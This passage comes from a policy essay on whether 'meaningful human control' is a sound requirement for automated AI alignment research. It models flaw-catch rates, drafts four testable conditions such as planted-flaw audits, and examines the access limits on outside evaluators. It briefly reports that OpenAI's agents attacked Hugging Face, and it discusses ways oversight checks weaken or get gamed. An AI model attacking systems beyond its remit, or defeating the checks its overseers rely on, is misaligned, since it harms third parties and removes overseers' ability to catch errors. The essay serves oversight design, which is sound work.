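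Balesni and the other critics could make this comparison because people know roughly what an employee can do, such as read the company's messages and talk to anyone at lunch. Nobody has a similarly clear idea of what "meaningful" control involves, so a laboratory could weaken its version without anyone being able to identify the change.

### Whether the label raises trust

The best evidence that readers trust a label of human oversight comes from a different field. In an online experiment in Japan, Naoki Aoki (2021) found that people put more trust in AI that draws up nursing-care plans when they were assured that humans were still in the decision loop. The participants were members of the public considering an unfamiliar service, so engineers deciding whether to rely on a finding might react differently. Green's warning about a false sense of security in government is based on how poorly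 people oversee algorithms, not on a measurement of anyone's trust.

News coverage shows how easily a hurried reader could take a statement about human control as an assurance that people review the work. In its account of METR's November findings, The Indian Express states that human researchers "remain in control of the process" because most of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant. That describes who does the work, but someone who relies on an assistant's results may check all of them or none.

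So there is good evidence that the label would reassure the public. The claim that it would also reassure the people who decide whether to train a model is a prediction, but a reasonable one if those people are senior managers who see only a summary.

### Whether other checks would go

Nobody seems to have studied whether a laboratory that advertises human oversight relaxes its other safeguards. European data-protection law, however, lets a company remove one protection by adding another, because the extra rights against automated decisions no longer apply once a person plays a real part in the decision. This is why the regulators had to insist that the person's part be meaningful.

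At the software company that set out to double its output, human review of code shrank as AI review spread. But the number of code changes had tripled, so human review might have fallen just as far without the AI reviewers. The claim that AI review will displace human review in laboratories is still a prediction.

The invented laboratory shows how much depends on it. Its 12-minute reviews catch 15% of the 40 flawed findings a week. Suppose it also has an independent team that repeats the experiments and catches half of the flaws. If the two checks miss flaws independently of each other, the number that get through is:

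40 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 17

Now the laboratory announces that its research is under meaningful human control. The reviewers' work doesn't change, but a manager decides that the replication team is an expensive duplicate and closes it. The number that get through is then 40 × 0.85 = 34, twice as many as before, even though the label implies more safety.

The two checks may overlap. Before the replication team closes, 20 flawed findings get through each week if the reviewers catch only flaws that replication would also catch, and 14 get through if they catch only flaws that replication misses. Closing the team lets between 14 and 20 more through each week, whatever the overlap.

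Adoption can still be worthwhile if it improves the reviewers' work. Let *r* be the share of flaws that replication catches, *q* the chance that adopting the phrase leads the laboratory to drop replication, and *h₀* and *h₁* the shares that reviewers catch before and after adoption. With independent checks, adoption lets more flawed findings through on average when:

(1 − h₁)(1 − r + qr) > (1 − h₀)(1 − r)

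The left-hand side is the average share of flaws that get through after adoption, and the right-hand side is the share that get through before it. Adoption does harm when dropping other checks lets through more flaws than the improvement in human review stops. If review doesn't improve, any chance of losing a useful check makes adoption harmful.

With the laboratory's figures, review has to improve by the following amounts for the laboratory to break even.

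| Chance that the laboratory drops replication | Share of flaws that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15%, as before |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 100% | 58% |

If adoption raised the reviewers' catch rate to 75%, only 10 flawed findings would get through without replication, and 5 with it. The case for adoption therefore depends on whether the phrase changes what reviewers do, and the phrase alone gives a laboratory no particular reason to change that.

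The calculation leaves out the harm from relying on findings for more important purposes. A manager who trusts the label might keep every check but use the findings to train the company's main model, for example, and the same 17 flaws would then do more damage.

### One requirement drafted in three ways

A legislator or a laboratory could try to prevent this by writing conditions into the requirement. The shortest draft has none:

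> The laboratory shall keep its automated alignment research under meaningful human control.

A second draft keeps that sentence and adds, "To do so, it shall meet at least these conditions":

1. Each quarter the laboratory plants at least 40 known flaws in its ordinary queue of findings, and its process stops at least 75% of them before adoption.
2. Before a finding shapes a model that the laboratory will use or release, a named person who approved the finding can explain to an outside examiner, without help from AI, how the agents reached it and what would show it to be wrong.
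3. When a reviewer rejects a finding, nobody adopts it until a second expert, with no stake in the schedule, has answered the objection in writing.
4. The laboratory drops no other check unless planted flaws show that the whole process still stops as many as before.

A third draft deletes the sentence about control and simply requires the laboratory to meet the four conditions.

| Case | Bare phrase | Phrase with conditions | Conditions alone |
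|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer signs each finding after 12 minutes | Arguable | Fails | Fails |
| Reviewers study a random 40 and can halt the batch | Arguable | Can pass | Can pass |
| A team can't explain its result | Arguable | Fails | Fails |
| A manager overrules a sound rejection | Arguable | Fails | Fails |

Under the draft that uses only the phrase, the laboratory with the 12-minute reviewer can truthfully reply that a person approved every finding. Under the other two drafts, the laboratory fails the first condition because its process stops about 15% of flaws. The 75% threshold is a choice, and a test with 40 planted flaws estimates the share a process stops only roughly, so a process with a true rate of 70% would still pass about 30% of the time.

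Judged by the phrase "meaningful human control" alone, the random sample could look worse than the signatures, because nobody reads nine-tenths of the findings. The sample easily meets the first condition if, after each halt, someone checks the batch before releasing it. It meets the second only if someone also studies each unread finding that the laboratory later uses for an important model.

But suppose the agents improve until only 4 findings a week are flawed. The same sample would trigger a halt in about 27% of weeks, so it would stop about 27% of the flaws and fail the first condition. Yet only about three flaws a week would get through, compared with 10 at a laboratory that caught 75% of 40. A sensible regulator would want to revise the threshold, perhaps by also limiting the number of flaws that get through.

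A team that can't explain its result might still be right about it. Agents may well find training methods that work for reasons nobody knows, and a rule against all such methods would exclude much of machine learning. The comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose allows for this by not expecting anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. The second condition similarly covers how the agents obtained the result and how it could be wrong. A team that could not explain either would not know whether its agents had tested the right thing.

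If "meaningful human control" is used without further conditions, a manager who overrules a sound rejection can say that a human made the decision. Under the third condition, he cannot overrule it unless an independent expert answers the objection. He could look for a compliant expert, but an examiner could at least assess the written answer.

### What the phrase adds to the conditions

Both drafts with conditions lead to the same verdict in every case. If the phrase is still useful once the conditions are written down, it must be for some reason other than its effect on the verdicts.

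"Meaningful human control" may state an aim that people can share even if they disagree about methods. Small and large laboratories may need different conditions, and so may research on code and research that people can check only by argument. The weapons talks suggest that an open phrase can keep people with such differences working on one text. But in September 2026 those talks kept the words about human control while dropping explainability, so sharing an aim does not protect the conditions.

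Human control may not be the right aim. The automated pipeline with no human reviewer let through only about two flawed findings a week, and its engineers understood how it worked. That laboratory could pass under the draft without the phrase if people could also explain the findings that shaped important models, but an examiner using the draft with the phrase might object that no human was controlling the day-to-day research. Those who believe people should decide such things, even if that means more errors, will welcome the objection. For everyone else, it would be clearer to state the aim as preventing flawed findings from shaping a model.

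A better argument for the phrase is that it gives a reason to revise conditions that have become weak. For instance, reviewers might learn to recognise planted flaws, so that a laboratory passes every test while real errors get through. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom warned that "the more concrete your red line", the further it gets from the risk that people worry about. If the rule also states a purpose, an examiner can say that a laboratory has met the conditions without achieving that purpose.

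A laboratory could use the same sentence to loosen the conditions, by arguing that it achieves meaningful control in some other way. The words "at least" in the second draft are meant to prevent this by making the conditions a floor, much as Crootof proposed that humanitarian law should be a floor for the phrase in war. A laboratory would have to meet all four conditions to claim meaningful control, and even then it might not have it.

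Another part of Anthropic's safety policy already pairs a vague label with a definition. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when its overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research plausibly explains the difference. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) used this definition to argue that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and read only the public version.

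METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the evidence is consistent with both positions. But Cotra and Anthropic disagree about a quantity, and better data could show who is right. The policy's definition makes this possible. If the policy had said only "dramatically accelerated", an outsider would have had nothing to calculate. The label mostly helps people refer to the definition.

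The last argument for keeping the phrase is that the public needs a name. Few people will read a table of detection rates, but a journalist or a legislator can ask whether a laboratory's research is under meaningful human control and expect an answer. However, Aoki's experiment suggests that a familiar name reassures people whether or not anyone has met the conditions. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to replace "meaningful" in the weapons debate, but laboratories have no established usage to keep. They could instead publish a result, such as "our process stopped 31 of 40 planted errors", which is no harder to understand than the phrase and less likely to reassure readers falsely.

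### Who could check the claim

Testing the four conditions would require an outsider to plant errors in the queue, question staff, trace what happened to rejected findings, and publish the results. The METR team inside Anthropic has much of the necessary access, but neither organisation appears to have announced such tests.

OpenAI's terms would make some of it difficult. An evaluator would probably first learn of an overruled rejection from a conversation or a Slack message. NPR reports that if employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its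 conclusions.

Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, and laboratories use their newest models for research before they release them. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority would learn of a failure even if the public did not.

Outside reviewers have already published conclusions unwelcome to a company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

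An evaluator's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it can tell the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and was written under older terms that let the company veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's November study of research speed, Anthropic gave METR access to far more of its data but redacted heavily, though METR could publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An evaluator with deep access may therefore know much more but give readers less to check. The November study doesn't show how embedded evaluation will work, because Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, describes the study as separate from the embedded evaluation programme.

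Evaluators face the same volume of material as reviewers. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators disclosed all this, which a nominal reviewer does not do. But if a laboratory announced that outsiders had confirmed its meaningful human control, readers would need to know how much of the work those outsiders had examined themselves.

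Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. The four conditions avoid much of this problem because they are less ambitious. The person who plants a flaw knows what it is, so an evaluator can count how many planted flaws a laboratory stops without answering any larger question about the model.

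AI companies choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or decide what they may see, and their findings can lead a regulator to restrict its business. Hadfield and Clark, whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues cite, want governments to license private regulators and require AI developers to let them verify compliance. For now, a laboratory that failed all four conditions might be embarrassed, but it could keep using both the finding and the phrase.
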